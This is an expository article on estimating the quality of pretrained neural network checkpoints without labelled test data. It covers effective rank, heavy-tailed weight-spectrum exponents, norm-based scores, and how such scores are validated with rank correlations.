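# Estimating the quality of pretrained models without labelled test data

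## What does it mean to judge a checkpoint without labels?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step, and a checkpoint is a copy of all of them, saved during training or at its end. Anyone with the file can run the network, train it further or adapt it to their own task. Developers often pretrain a network on a large general dataset and publish the checkpoint for others to reuse. Public hubs such as Hugging Face now offer far more checkpoints than any one user could try.

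People usually judge a checkpoint by its performance on labelled test data, which consists of inputs not used in training and their correct answers. A label-free score is a number meant to indicate quality without those answers. Some label-free scores are also data-free, meaning they are computed from the weights alone.

Labels can be missing for ordinary reasons. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, start from the case where a model's user is not its developer. Such a user may not know what data the model was trained on or how training went, and may have no test set. Good labels can also be so expensive that their cost decides whether a project goes ahead. Some applications have no obvious test. A chatbot ultimately needs human judges, and a program that sorts customers into clusters has no correct answer to compare with.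 A hospital may hold scans that it cannot show to outside annotators. A company that moves into a new language or installs a new sensor will have inputs long before it has labels.

Sometimes the difficulty is the number of candidates. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) point out in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* that even labelled tests that are light on resources require substantial resources when run on every model in a public repository. In robotics, testing even one checkpoint is resource-intensive because it has to attempt the task repeatedly on a real machine.

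### Four meanings of quality

Papers on label-free scores use "quality" for at least four different quantities:

- Accuracy on the original task, which is the share of correct answers on fresh data of the kind the network trained on.
- The generalisation gap, which is the difference between performance on the training data and performance on test data.
- Linear-probe accuracy on a new task. Here one freezes the network, takes the features (the vector of internal activations that it produces for each input) and fits a simple linear classifier to them with labels from the new task.
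- Performance after fine-tuning, where training continues on the new task and changes the network's own weights.

One checkpoint can have a smaller gap between training and test error than another and still have a higher test error. Suppose checkpoint A gets 2% of its training examples wrong and 10% of its test examples, while checkpoint B gets 12% and 15% wrong. B has the smaller gap, 3 points against 8, but A makes fewer mistakes on new data. Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, use this kind of case to show that ranking the gaps perfectly and knowing both training errors is not enough to rank the test errors. The distinction matters less for image classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly, because their gap is nearly the same as their test error. Language models rarely fit their training data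 that closely. Among the 360 translation models that Yang and colleagues trained, scores that measure the size of the weights tracked the gap fairly well but often ranked the models in the wrong order for translation quality. They class 18 of the 28 scores they compared as predictors of the gap.

Linear probes and fine-tuning also part ways, and a well-known pair of vision models shows it. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, pretrained a network called MAE by hiding most of each image and training the network to fill in the missing pixels. They compared it with MoCo v3, whose training instead pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same picture. Both networks had the same large vision-transformer architecture, and both faced ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset. The accuracies were:

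| Checkpoint | Linear probe | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| MAE | 75.8% | 85.9% |

MoCo v3 is the better choice for someone who plans to freeze the network, but MAE is better for fine-tuning. Kaiming He and colleagues attribute this reversal to MAE's features, which are strong but less linearly separable, so a linear classifier cannot use all the information in them. In a separate run, retraining only the last of the network's 24 blocks raised MAE's accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) instead attributes such differences mainly to architecture. That may hold across a broad collection of models, but it cannot explain the reversal here, because both models have the same architecture.

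The same thing can happen between two checkpoints of a single training run. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of the language model OLMo-1B after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (word pieces) of pretraining. The later checkpoint was better before further training, but after both went through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, it was more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. The effect is not universal, since Springer and colleagues did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at the same token counts. Still, it shows that which checkpoint is better can depend on what will be done with it next.

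### What the scores need

Label-free scores differ a good deal in what they ask of the user.

| Family of scores | What the user must have | Where labels come in |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | The weight matrices; a few scores also need the weights from before training | In checking the score against known accuracies |
| Weights and unlabelled inputs | The checkpoint and a sample of inputs from the task | In checking the score, and sometimes in choosing its settings |
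| Several models | The answers of two or more checkpoints to the same unlabelled inputs | Not in measuring agreement, but often in turning agreement into an accuracy estimate |
| Labels from another distribution | Unlabelled inputs from the new source, and labelled data from a different source, usually that of the training data | In fitting the link between score and accuracy |
| A training set of models | A model zoo: a large collection of trained networks with recorded accuracies | In measuring the accuracy of every network in the zoo |

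Scores in the same row can differ slightly in the inputs they need, and this can decide whether a score is usable. Of the 28 scores that Yang and colleagues list, 16 take only weights. Two of those 16 measure how far the weights have moved since the start of training, so they also need the starting weights, which public hubs seldom supply.

"Label-free" normally means that a score needs no labels when someone applies it, but labels have usually been used earlier. Often they were used to train the checkpoint itself. Of the 260 vision models compared by Arputharaj and colleagues, 209 came from supervised training, which uses labelled examples. Labels are also needed to determine whether a higher or lower score is better. Yang and colleagues found a negative correlation between weight-size scores and translation quality in their experiments, but other published experiments found a positive one.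 Without labels, a user can't tell which case applies and therefore whether to flip the sign of the score.

Other methods replace labels with examples of correct behaviour, so they are not label-free in the sense used here. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026), for example, saves robot time by ranking checkpoints of a robot controller without running the robot. It compares each checkpoint's proposed movements with recordings of successful attempts. Transferability scores that use features and target labels to estimate how well a model will fine-tune are not label-free either.

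### Singular values, spectrum and effective rank

Many scores computed from weights or features reduce a large matrix to one number, usually through its singular values. For example, a feature matrix X has one row for each input and one column for each feature. The singular value decomposition splits X into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are the amounts of stretch, from largest to smallest. A large value marks a direction in which the features vary a lot (or have a large average), and a value near zero marks a direction the network hardly uses.

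The eigenvalues of XᵀX are the squares of the singular values of X, so λᵢ = σᵢ². If we first subtract each feature's average, dividing these eigenvalues by the number of inputs minus one gives the variance of the features along each direction. Similarly, the eigenvalues of WᵀW are the squared singular values of a weight matrix W, and the weight exponent describes how the largest of them become rarer as their size increases. The set of a matrix's singular values or eigenvalues is called its spectrum.

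The ordinary rank of a matrix counts its non-zero singular values. That is of little use for a trained network, where noise keeps nearly all of them slightly above zero. Effective rank gives small values a small say instead. One divides each singular value by the sum of all of them, computes the entropy of the resulting shares, and takes the exponential:

pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

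Matrices with singular values (4, 4, 4, 4) and (13, 1, 1, 1) both have ordinary rank 4, and both sets of values sum to 16. In the first, all four directions contribute equally, so every share is 1/4, the entropy is ln 4 and the effective rank is exactly 4. In the second, one share is 0.8125 and the other three are 0.0625 each, so the entropy is about 0.69 and the effective rank is about 2.

The result depends on whether the formula uses singular values or eigenvalues. In the lopsided case, the eigenvalues are (169, 1, 1, 1), which would give an effective rank of about 1.1. RankMe, a common label-free score for features, uses singular values. Arputharaj and colleagues suspect that effective rank is better at exposing a collapse, in which the features shrink into a few directions, than at measuring quality. The formula counts every direction with high variance, whether or not it helps distinguish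 the classes.

### How researchers check a score

To validate a score, researchers collect a set of models, measure each model's true quality with labels, compute its score, and compare the two orderings. They usually summarize the comparison with a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for opposite ones. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the models' ranks in the two orderings. Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs that the score orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs.

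*How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a weighted tau that researchers now commonly use for transferability scores. Each pair of models has a weight of 1/(r+1) + 1/(s+1), where r and s are the two models' positions in the true ranking, counted from zero. The pair in first and second place therefore has a weight of 1.5, and the pair in ninth and tenth place has a weight of about 0.2.

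How informative a rank correlation is depends on the set of models used to compute it. Martin and colleagues report that all four weight-based scores in their study reached a tau of magnitude 1.0 on five ResNets and on four DenseNets. Four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a perfect match is not very hard to get. On a larger set of 19 ResNets, the magnitudes for the same scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.89.

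Mixing different kinds of model can distort the correlation between score and quality in either direction. For effective rank on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, Arputharaj and colleagues found a rho of 0.24 across all their models, but between 0.60 and 0.90 within each of four architecture groups. When Yang and colleagues added models trained with very high learning rates, the overall trend between score and quality was the opposite of the trend within the groups, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox.

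Selection cost, which some papers call regret, is closer to what a user cares about. It is the performance lost by taking the checkpoint with the best score instead of the best checkpoint available. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) measured it on small image encoders trained on pictures from a generator with known settings, which made it possible to check at every checkpoint how well a linear readout recovered those settings. In nine of ten standard runs, the encoder learned the settings and then abruptly lost part of what it had learned, while the training loss kept improving and the effective rank rose. In those declining runs, choosing a checkpoint by loss, by effective rank or by a related score called LiDAR lost a median of 0.21 in R², the share of variation that the readout explains. Taking the last checkpoint lost the same amount. This is a small case study with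 one generator and essentially one training method, but it shows why a selection cost should be compared with that of a simple rule, such as taking the last checkpoint.

Trivial baselines can rank pretrained models well. Singh and colleagues took the eleven vision models in the standard benchmark for transferability scores, ranked them once, mostly by size, and used that ranking for every dataset without looking at the data. It reached an average weighted tau of 0.91, while the best real score, which had access to the target labels, reached 0.57. When they removed the larger members of each family and left one model per architecture, all the scores fell below 0.6 on most of the datasets. A score tested on models of very different sizes may therefore measure little more than size. One remedy, used by Arputharaj and colleagues, is to recompute the correlation while holding the number of parameters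 fixed.

Checkpoints from a single run are all the same size, and the natural baseline is the last one saved. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared selection rules with this baseline on 60 runs in which language models learned to solve mathematics problems. Selection by validation loss, which uses labels, did 0.70 percentage points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. A label-free rule, which picks the checkpoint whose answers most often match the majority answer across the run, did 0.15 points better than the last checkpoint, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to +0.37. It clearly beat validation loss but may not have beaten the last checkpoint. Selection by accuracy on about 300 labelled questions gained only 0.01 points over the last checkpoint, so the small gain was not specific to label-free selection.

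### Why a good correlation can still pick a bad checkpoint

A rank correlation averages over all pairs of checkpoints, and most pairs don't include the best one. With ten checkpoints, only nine of the 45 pairs do. Suppose a score orders all ten correctly except that it moves the fourth-best to the top. Three pairs are now wrong, tau is 0.87 and rho is 0.93, which most papers would report as an excellent result. But if the best checkpoint has an accuracy of 90% and the fourth-best 84%, a user who picks the top-scoring checkpoint loses six points. Conversely, a score that ranks the best checkpoint first and the other nine in reverse order has a rho of −0.45, but the user loses no accuracy.

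In real comparisons too, a score's correlation with accuracy is only loosely related to how much accuracy is lost by using it to select a model. *NEX* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing among language models made by blending the weights of two parent models, with about 20 blends in each of four families and five reasoning benchmarks. It reports Pearson correlations, which compare values rather than ranks. Answer length had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy, and selecting by it lost an average of 6.22 points. The paper's own score, which follows how neurons come into use during an answer, had a only slightly higher correlation of 0.78 but lost less than half as much, 2.67 points. This score also had a higher correlation in one family than in another (0.78 against 0.60) but lost more accuracy there (5.70 points against 2.05).

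Picking the wrong checkpoint matters less when the leading checkpoints perform similarly. In the simulated robot tasks of Kim and colleagues, with twelve checkpoints per run, rho averaged 0.83, yet the best checkpoint received the top score in only 44% of runs. The average loss in performance was still small, 0.082 on a normalised scale, because most of the wrong picks were nearly as good as the best checkpoint. Kim and colleagues propose using their score to shortlist checkpoints for trials on the real robot.

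## What do the eigenvalues of weight matrices predict?

The least demanding label-free scores need only the checkpoint file. Most use the eigenvalues of the network's weight matrices, and the best-known theory behind them is heavy-tailed self-regularization. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) examined the weights of well-known image classifiers, such as AlexNet and Inception, and of small networks they trained themselves. They concluded that training itself regularizes the network, meaning that it limits overfitting, even when the developer adds no explicit penalty. According to the theory, this regularization leaves a recognisable pattern in the eigenvalues, which the free tool WeightWatcher measures.

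### How training changes a random matrix

Before training, the weights are usually independent random numbers. Random matrix theory predicts the eigenvalues of such a matrix very accurately. Let W have N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M, and let its entries have mean zero and variance σ². For large matrices, practically all the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N lie between two limits, known as the Marchenko–Pastur edges:

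σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))²

If σ² is 1 and the matrix has four times as many rows as columns, the limits are 0.25 and 2.25. The eigenvalues form a compact hump, called the bulk, with a sharp right edge. An eigenvalue of 10 would be a clear sign that the entries are not independent.

Training introduces correlations between the weights, and these push some eigenvalues past the edge of the bulk. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, list the six phases that Martin and Mahoney distinguish. At first the spectrum looks random. A few eigenvalues then cross the edge, and later some stand apart from the bulk as spikes. As the correlations strengthen, the bulk starts to decay, until the whole right side of the spectrum becomes a long tail. In the last phase, rank collapse, the layer has lost most of its information. Not every layer goes through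 all six phases. Smaller training batches usually move a layer further through them.

In the theory, the long tail is called heavy and is modelled as a power law. Between a lower cut-off and the largest eigenvalue, the density of eigenvalues at λ is proportional to λ^(−α), where α is the weight exponent. Doubling λ divides the density by four when α is 2 and by sixteen when α is 4, so a smaller α means a heavier tail, with relatively more large eigenvalues. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the tail is a straight line with slope −α.

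Martin and colleagues borrow from physics to explain why heavy tails go with good models. Strongly correlated physical systems show power laws because they have structure at many scales. On this view, a well-trained network has picked up correlations in its data at many scales. They concede that "scale" is less clearly defined for images and text than for physical systems, and they leave open what produces the tails, though noise in the training algorithm is one candidate. Later attempts at an explanation include the free-energy account in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026).

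### The WeightWatcher calculation

To get one number for a whole checkpoint, WeightWatcher goes through five steps.

1. It takes the weight matrix of each layer and ignores the biases. A fully connected layer has one matrix. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, has a separate matrix for each position in the filter, so a layer with 3×3 filters has nine.
2. For each matrix it forms X = WᵀW and computes the eigenvalues.
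3. It chooses the cut-off λ_min, where the tail begins. For each candidate cut-off it fits a power law to the eigenvalues above it and measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the actual cumulative distribution and the fitted one. The cut-off with the smallest distance wins.
4. It computes the weight exponent from the n eigenvalues at or above the cut-off: α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).
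5. It averages α over the layers.

Several of these steps involve a choice that can change the result. Martin and colleagues describe three ways to get eigenvalues from a convolutional layer and use the separate matrices because that is the fastest. When they average scores over the layers of GPT models, they leave out the embedding layers, which turn words into vectors and have a very different scale. A later paper, *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021), excludes layers with an α of 8 or more because such values suggest that a power law does not describe the layer at all.

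Averaging α across layers can also hide problems in individual layers. According to the theory, a very low α is a sign of overfitting and a high one is a sign of too little training. But a network with half its layers at 1.5 and half at 4.5 has the same average as a network with every layer at 3.

### Other scores from the same eigenvalues

Older scores use norms, which measure the size of the weight matrices. These scores come from statistical learning theory, which puts an upper bound on how far test error can exceed training error. The bound grows with the product of the layers' norms. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the usual score is the average log norm over the layers, and a lower score is supposed to mean a better model. The Frobenius norm uses the sum of all the eigenvalues, and the spectral norm uses only the largest, λ_max.

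Martin and Mahoney call the log norms scale scores and α a shape score. Multiplying every weight in a layer by 10 multiplies its eigenvalues by 100, which raises the log norms but does not change α, because α depends only on ratios of eigenvalues. Alpha-hat combines the two kinds of score by multiplying each layer's α by log λ_max and averaging the products. It approximates the log alpha-norm, which is the logarithm of Σ λᵢ^α.

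Stable rank is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. It is near 1 when one eigenvalue makes up nearly all of the sum, and equals the number of eigenvalues when they are all the same. It responds to the largest eigenvalue much more strongly than effective rank does.

### A worked example

Suppose a small layer has the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. With the cut-off at 1, all five are in the tail. Their ratios to the cut-off are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the logarithms of these ratios sum to 10 ln 2, or 6.93. The weight exponent is therefore 1 + 5/6.93 = 1.72. With the cut-off at 2, four eigenvalues remain, the logarithms sum to 6 ln 2, or 4.16, and the exponent is 1 + 4/4.16 = 1.96. With the cut-off at 4, the exponent is 2.44.

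The other scores follow directly (logarithms here are to base 10):

| Score | Cut-off at 1 | Cut-off at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight exponent α | 1.72 | 1.96 |
| Log Frobenius norm (log of 31) | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Log spectral norm (log of 16) | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Alpha-hat | 2.07 | 2.36 |
| Log alpha-norm | 2.23 | 2.49 |
| Stable rank (31/16) | 1.94 | 1.94 |

The effective rank of the same layer, computed from its singular values, is about 4.5.

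Moving the cut-off from 2 to 4 takes the exponent across 2, the usual threshold for overfitting, even though the matrix is the same. The rule in step 3 would narrowly choose a cut-off of 1, where the distance between data and fit is about 0.23, compared with 0.25 at a cut-off of 2. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, so a single one matters much less. Even so, Martin and Mahoney call power-law fitting "very finicky" and recommend looking at the plots as well. They found no clear best cut-off in some of the contest models.

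Some researchers don't search for a cut-off. *AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) always takes the largest half of the eigenvalues as the tail. Yang and colleagues place the cut-off at the peak of the spectrum for some of their fits, partly because this is faster and partly because the results are more stable. Values of α from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

The tail may also not be a power law, since other distributions, such as the log-normal, can look almost straight on logarithmic axes too. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025), which uses the spectrum to decide when to stop training, compares power-law, log-normal and exponential fits on a transformer's attention matrices. It counts a matrix as clearly heavy-tailed if the power law fits significantly better than the exponential, which is a weak test because log-normal data can pass it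 too.

### What counts as a good exponent?

Sources disagree about the healthy range for α. Preen and Smith give 2 to 4, and treat anything above 4 as a sign of an undertrained or nearly random layer. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, say the theory's own papers and website support a range of 2 to 6. Martin and colleagues expect 2 to 4 in well-trained networks but warn only about values well above 6. They report that nearly all the exponents in the first study lay between 1.5 and 5.

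Estimates of the exponent α are least reliable when α is large, which is also when it serves as a warning. According to Martin and colleagues, the fitting method works very well for exponents between 2 and 4 but is imprecise outside that range, especially above it. They advise reading a value such as 9 simply as "large". Yang and colleagues advise against using a power-law exponent at all when the tail has no straight section, which in their experience usually happens when α is above 4.

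Another weakness of scale scores is that some can change when the network's outputs do not. A ReLU is a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a network has two layers with a ReLU between them, multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second layer's by 10 leaves every output the same. Mason-Williams and colleagues use this to show that a layer's norms can take any value without changing what the network does. They write that the same is true of averages over layers. That holds for plain norms but not for log norms, where the increase in one layer cancels the decrease in the other. Alpha-hat does change unless both layers have the same α. If the first layer has an α of 4 and the second an α of 2, this rescaling raises alpha-hat by 2.

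The exponent α itself passes this test, which is why Mason-Williams and colleagues focus on it in their main experiments, where they replace trained layers with random ones. Rescaling is also less of a concern when all the candidates come from one training recipe, because the recipe sets the scale of the layers in much the same way each time.

### Evidence from public models

Martin and colleagues tested the scores in a meta-analysis. They downloaded hundreds of public models rather than training their own, computed the scores from the weights, and compared them with the accuracies that others had reported. Computing the scores required no labels, but the reported accuracies came from labelled tests.

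Within families of well-trained image classifiers, every score predicted test error well. On 19 ResNets, a linear fit on alpha-hat explained 89% of the variation in test error, compared with 81% for the log Frobenius norm and 74% for the log spectral norm. On the VGG family, an older and simpler design, the log spectral norm explained more than alpha-hat, 98% compared with 92%. Alpha-hat's advantage is therefore moderate and depends on the family. Models in these families differ mainly in depth, and deeper ones are usually more accurate, so ranking them by depth would also have worked well.

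The wider analysis is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It covers 108 of more than 400 models, because Martin and colleagues kept only architectures with at least five models and a positive correlation between score and test error. The second condition excludes architectures for which the scores ranked models the wrong way round. Without labels, someone with a new architecture cannot know whether it meets that condition.

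The scores had more trouble separating well-trained models from poorly trained ones. OpenAI's original GPT and its GPT2-small have the same architecture and number of layers, but Martin and colleagues describe the first as the product of a deficient dataset and the second as much improved. If smaller is better, GPT should have the higher scores. It has the lowest of all five models:

| Model | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Alpha-hat |
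|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.64 | 1.72 | 7.01 |
| GPT2-small | 2.04 | 2.54 | 9.62 |
| GPT2-medium | 2.08 | 2.58 | 9.74 |
| GPT2-large | 1.85 | 1.99 | 7.67 |
| GPT2-xl | 1.86 | 1.92 | 7.17 |

Anyone choosing by any of these three scores would have wrongly picked GPT over GPT2-xl. Martin and colleagues attribute the error to what they call scale collapse, in which some layers of a poorly trained model have unusually small norms. Alpha-hat is calculated partly from each layer's norm, so it has the same problem.

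The plain average of α correctly ranks GPT2-small above GPT. Every layer in GPT2-small has an α of 6 or less, while some layers in GPT reach 12. But the average barely distinguishes among the good models. GPT2-medium and GPT2-xl average 3.82 and 3.81, and GPT2-large, at 3.97, ranks below GPT2-medium. Martin and colleagues therefore recommend alpha-hat for ranking well-trained models of one family and average α for spotting badly trained ones. This advice is sensible, but to follow it a user must already have some idea of how well the candidates were trained.

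The norms fail in the same way, on a smaller scale, for a compressed ResNet20. Compression lowered its accuracy from 91.45% to 91.02%, but also lowered its average spectral norm, which should indicate higher accuracy. Average α correctly changed in the direction that indicates lower accuracy. However, the two accuracies are so close that this example adds little evidence.

The exponent α also depends on architecture. In VGG networks, it rises from about 2 in the early convolutional layers to about 5 in the later ones. In the deepest ResNet, it stays near 2 through most of the network. In DenseNets, where every layer connects to many others, α varies erratically and reaches about 8. Martin and colleagues suggest that DenseNets have too many connections, but warn against comparing very different architectures by any of these scores.

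### Translation and language models

Public models come with whatever settings their developers chose, so Yang and colleagues trained 360 translation models of their own in order to change one setting at a time. They used five amounts of training data, from 160,000 to 2.56 million German–English sentence pairs, along with eight learning rates, five widths and five depths. They measured quality with BLEU, which counts how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference.

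In one test, Yang and colleagues followed each model through training and checked whether each score rose and fell with BLEU. Shape scores tracked BLEU most closely. Norms tracked the generalisation gap but misjudged quality. This can happen because, during training, the weights tend to grow and the model fits its training data more closely. Test performance also improves, but by less, so a larger norm goes with both a larger gap and a better model. Scores that use training data, such as those based on the model's margin of confidence, had the same problem, and the team found none that predicted test performance satisfactorily.

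The best score in this test was the rate of an exponential distribution fitted to the eigenvalues, and the second best came from fitting a power law with an exponential cut-off. This result supports the idea that the shape of the spectrum tracks quality better than its size does. It gives little support to the power law itself, because an exponential distribution has a light tail, whereas a power law has a heavy one.

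In another test, Yang and colleagues compared only models with the best learning rate and depth for each amount of data, and all six shape scores they plotted ranked the models correctly. However, they needed BLEU scores, and therefore reference translations, to find those settings. Models with poor settings could reverse the trend. When they varied only the amount of data, several shape scores reached rank correlations close to 1. Stable rank failed when they varied the width, because larger matrices tend to have a larger stable rank regardless of the model's quality.

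Results were weaker for the 51 pretrained language models that Yang and colleagues downloaded, which included BERT, GPT2 and T5 models. Shape scores again did better than norms, but no score had a particularly strong rank correlation. The comparison also used size in place of measured quality, counting a score as correct if it favoured the larger or deeper model in a family. It is usually reasonable to assume that the larger model in a family is better, but models can be ranked by size without computing eigenvalues.

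One test used 24 small BERT models, one for each combination of four widths and six depths. The rate from the fitted power law with an exponential cut-off correctly ranked wider models as better, but it also ranked shallower models as better when they are in fact worse. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which measures the quality of the same fit, gave the correct trend for both width and depth.

### How depth can reverse a ranking

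Martin and Mahoney found a more systematic version of this problem in the models from a 2020 contest on predicting generalisation. The organisers supplied about 150 image classifiers in two collections. One contained VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, and the other contained networks of a different design trained on photographs of house numbers. Each collection had several groups of networks. Networks within a group had the same depth and differed mainly in training settings such as batch size and weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights.

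Across all the networks in the house-number collection, the better ones had smaller spectral norms, as expected from learning theory, and larger exponents, contrary to the theory of heavy tails. Among networks of the same depth, both relationships reversed, which is another instance of Simpson's paradox.

A small example with invented numbers shows how it works:

| Network | Layers | Test accuracy | α | Log spectral norm | α × log norm |
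|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 80% | 3.0 | 1.60 | 4.80 |
| B | 7 | 82% | 2.8 | 1.65 | 4.62 |
| C | 7 | 84% | 2.6 | 1.70 | 4.42 |
| D | 13 | 90% | 4.0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| E | 13 | 92% | 3.7 | 1.04 | 3.85 |
| F | 13 | 94% | 3.4 | 1.08 | 3.67 |

Within both the shallow and the deep group, the best network has the lowest α. But the deep networks are all better than the shallow ones and all have a higher α, so choosing the lowest α overall gives C, which is ten points worse than F. The norm correctly ranks the deep networks above the shallow ones, but it ranks the networks within each group in reverse order. Choosing the lowest norm therefore gives D, which is four points below the best network.

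The product in the last column, a simplified alpha-hat, ranks all six correctly because each factor offsets the other's error. This depends on the sizes of the differences. If the log norms of D, E and F had been 1.00, 1.15 and 1.30, the products would have been 4.00, 4.26 and 4.42, and the three deep networks would have been ranked in reverse order.

Both outcomes occur in the contest data. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between score and test accuracy at fixed depth. If a smaller score means a better network, tau should be negative.

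| Score | VGG-like networks | House-number networks |
|---|---|---|
| Log spectral norm | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Average α | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| Alpha-hat | 0.11 | −0.53 |
| Distance between data and power-law fit | −0.22 | −0.66 |

Average α has the expected sign in all ten groups, but its tau ranges from −0.10 to −0.87. The spectral norm has the wrong sign in all ten. Alpha-hat works well for the house-number networks, where Martin and Mahoney show that it removes the paradox. For the VGG-like networks, its tau is close to zero in most groups, but in one group it is 0.70, a strong correlation in the wrong direction.

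Martin and Mahoney conclude that scale scores follow large changes such as depth, while shape scores follow finer changes in training. The claim about shape has better support. Pooling all depths in the VGG-like collection did not reverse the trends. Better networks still had larger norms and smaller exponents, so the norm was wrong in aggregate as well. Martin and Mahoney suspect that many of those networks were overtrained, since higher training accuracy often went with lower test accuracy. Average α is safer than the norm for choosing between checkpoints of the same architecture, but no score in the contest worked in both collections for choosing between different depths.

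### Pruning, weight decay and privacy

Researchers have also used the weight exponent to compare layers within a single model. *AlphaPruning* (2024) uses it to decide how many weights to remove from each layer of a large language model. It removes fewer from layers whose eigenvalue distributions have heavier tails, on the reasoning that these layers have learned more.

AlphaDecay, a method by He, Jaiswal and colleagues, applies a similar idea during training. Developers normally apply the same weight decay to every part of a model. AlphaDecay measures α for each attention and feed-forward matrix every 500 steps, then applies stronger decay to matrices with a high α and weaker decay to those with a low α. The experiments used language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts held-out text better. With each method at its best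 decay setting, AlphaDecay lowered perplexity from 22.99 to 22.55 at 135 million parameters and from 14.66 to 14.55 at 1 billion. Across six random seeds at 135 million parameters, the improvement was much larger than the variation between seeds.

This is good evidence that differences in α between the parts of a model carry useful information, but not that a checkpoint with a lower average α is better. AlphaDecay tries to make the exponents more equal by lowering the high ones and raising the low ones. If a lower α were always better, raising it in the attention layers would do harm. Setting the decay by the size of each matrix's gradients, without using α, still gave between half and three quarters of the improvement, depending on the decay setting.

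A model can have healthier exponents and still perform worse. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compares language models that use a standard normalisation step with models that instead use a function limiting the size of the activations. In one pair trained on 118 million tokens, 92.2% of the modified model's layers had an α below 6, against 63.6% of the standard model's, but the modified model's validation loss was 27.9% higher. Choosing between the two by average α would have picked the worse model. According to the paper, the replacement gives the weights more structure but also limits learning when data is plentiful.

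Preen and Smith tested whether the same scores could be used to flag, with little computation, models that might reveal whether a particular person's record was in their training data. The standard way to measure this privacy risk is to attack the model, and their attack required 64 additional models for comparison. They trained 44 simple networks on CIFAR-10 and another 44 on a table of numerical data called Volkert, then compared the attack's success with scores from the weights. Stable rank had a rank correlation of 0.87 with overall attack success on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 on Volkert. The generalisation gap, which needs labelled data, had correlations of 0.67 and 0.54. Average α was inconsistent, with correlations of −0.08 and 0.61.

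Predicting leakage is a different task from predicting accuracy, and the two conflict in these networks. Under the theory, a high stable rank means weak self-regularization and so worse generalisation, but here a higher stable rank went with higher test accuracy, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.57. Preen and Smith think stable rank mainly reflected the network's capacity, since larger matrices naturally have a higher stable rank. Bigger networks were both more accurate and easier to attack. The log alpha-norm, which they recommend for detecting attacks that produce very few false positives, had a weak negative correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-10 (−0.22) and a moderate positive one on Volkert (0.44). Using it to choose the more accurate network would therefore have meant preferring low values on CIFAR-10 and high values on Volkert.

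## Do weight spectra measure quality or only accompany it?

Weight spectra correlate strongly with accuracy in some model families, but the correlation is reversed in others. The spectrum may be part of what makes a network good, in which case a spectral score should carry over to new architectures and training recipes. Or good networks may have typical spectra only because developers initialise and train them in similar ways. A new recipe can then break the correlation without warning.

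Some papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that weight spectra measure quality, and others argue that they only accompany it. Martin and Mahoney have each co-written a paper that derives a score from a model of learning. Critics have built networks in which the spectrum does not predict accuracy.

### SETOL's conditions for an ideal layer

*SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) proposes a "semi-empirical" theory, which combines derived formulas with quantities measured on real networks. It adapts an older model from statistical physics in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Here the teacher is a trained layer, and the students are random matrices whose eigenvalues follow the same kind of distribution. The layer's quality is the average overlap between students and teacher. For very wide layers, the squared quality reduces to a sum with one term for each eigenvalue in the tail. The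 weight exponent α and alpha-hat follow from further assumptions about the tail's shape.

In this theory a layer is ideal when a power law with α close to 2 fits the tail and the product of the tail eigenvalues, the determinant of the tail, is 1. The second condition does not follow from the first. It comes from a change of variables in the derivation that has to preserve volume. The small layer with eigenvalues 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 fails it, because their product is 1,024. Dividing them all by 4 brings the product to 1 and leaves α at 1.72. The determinant condition depends on the scale of the weights, so a user must choose a normalisation before checking it.

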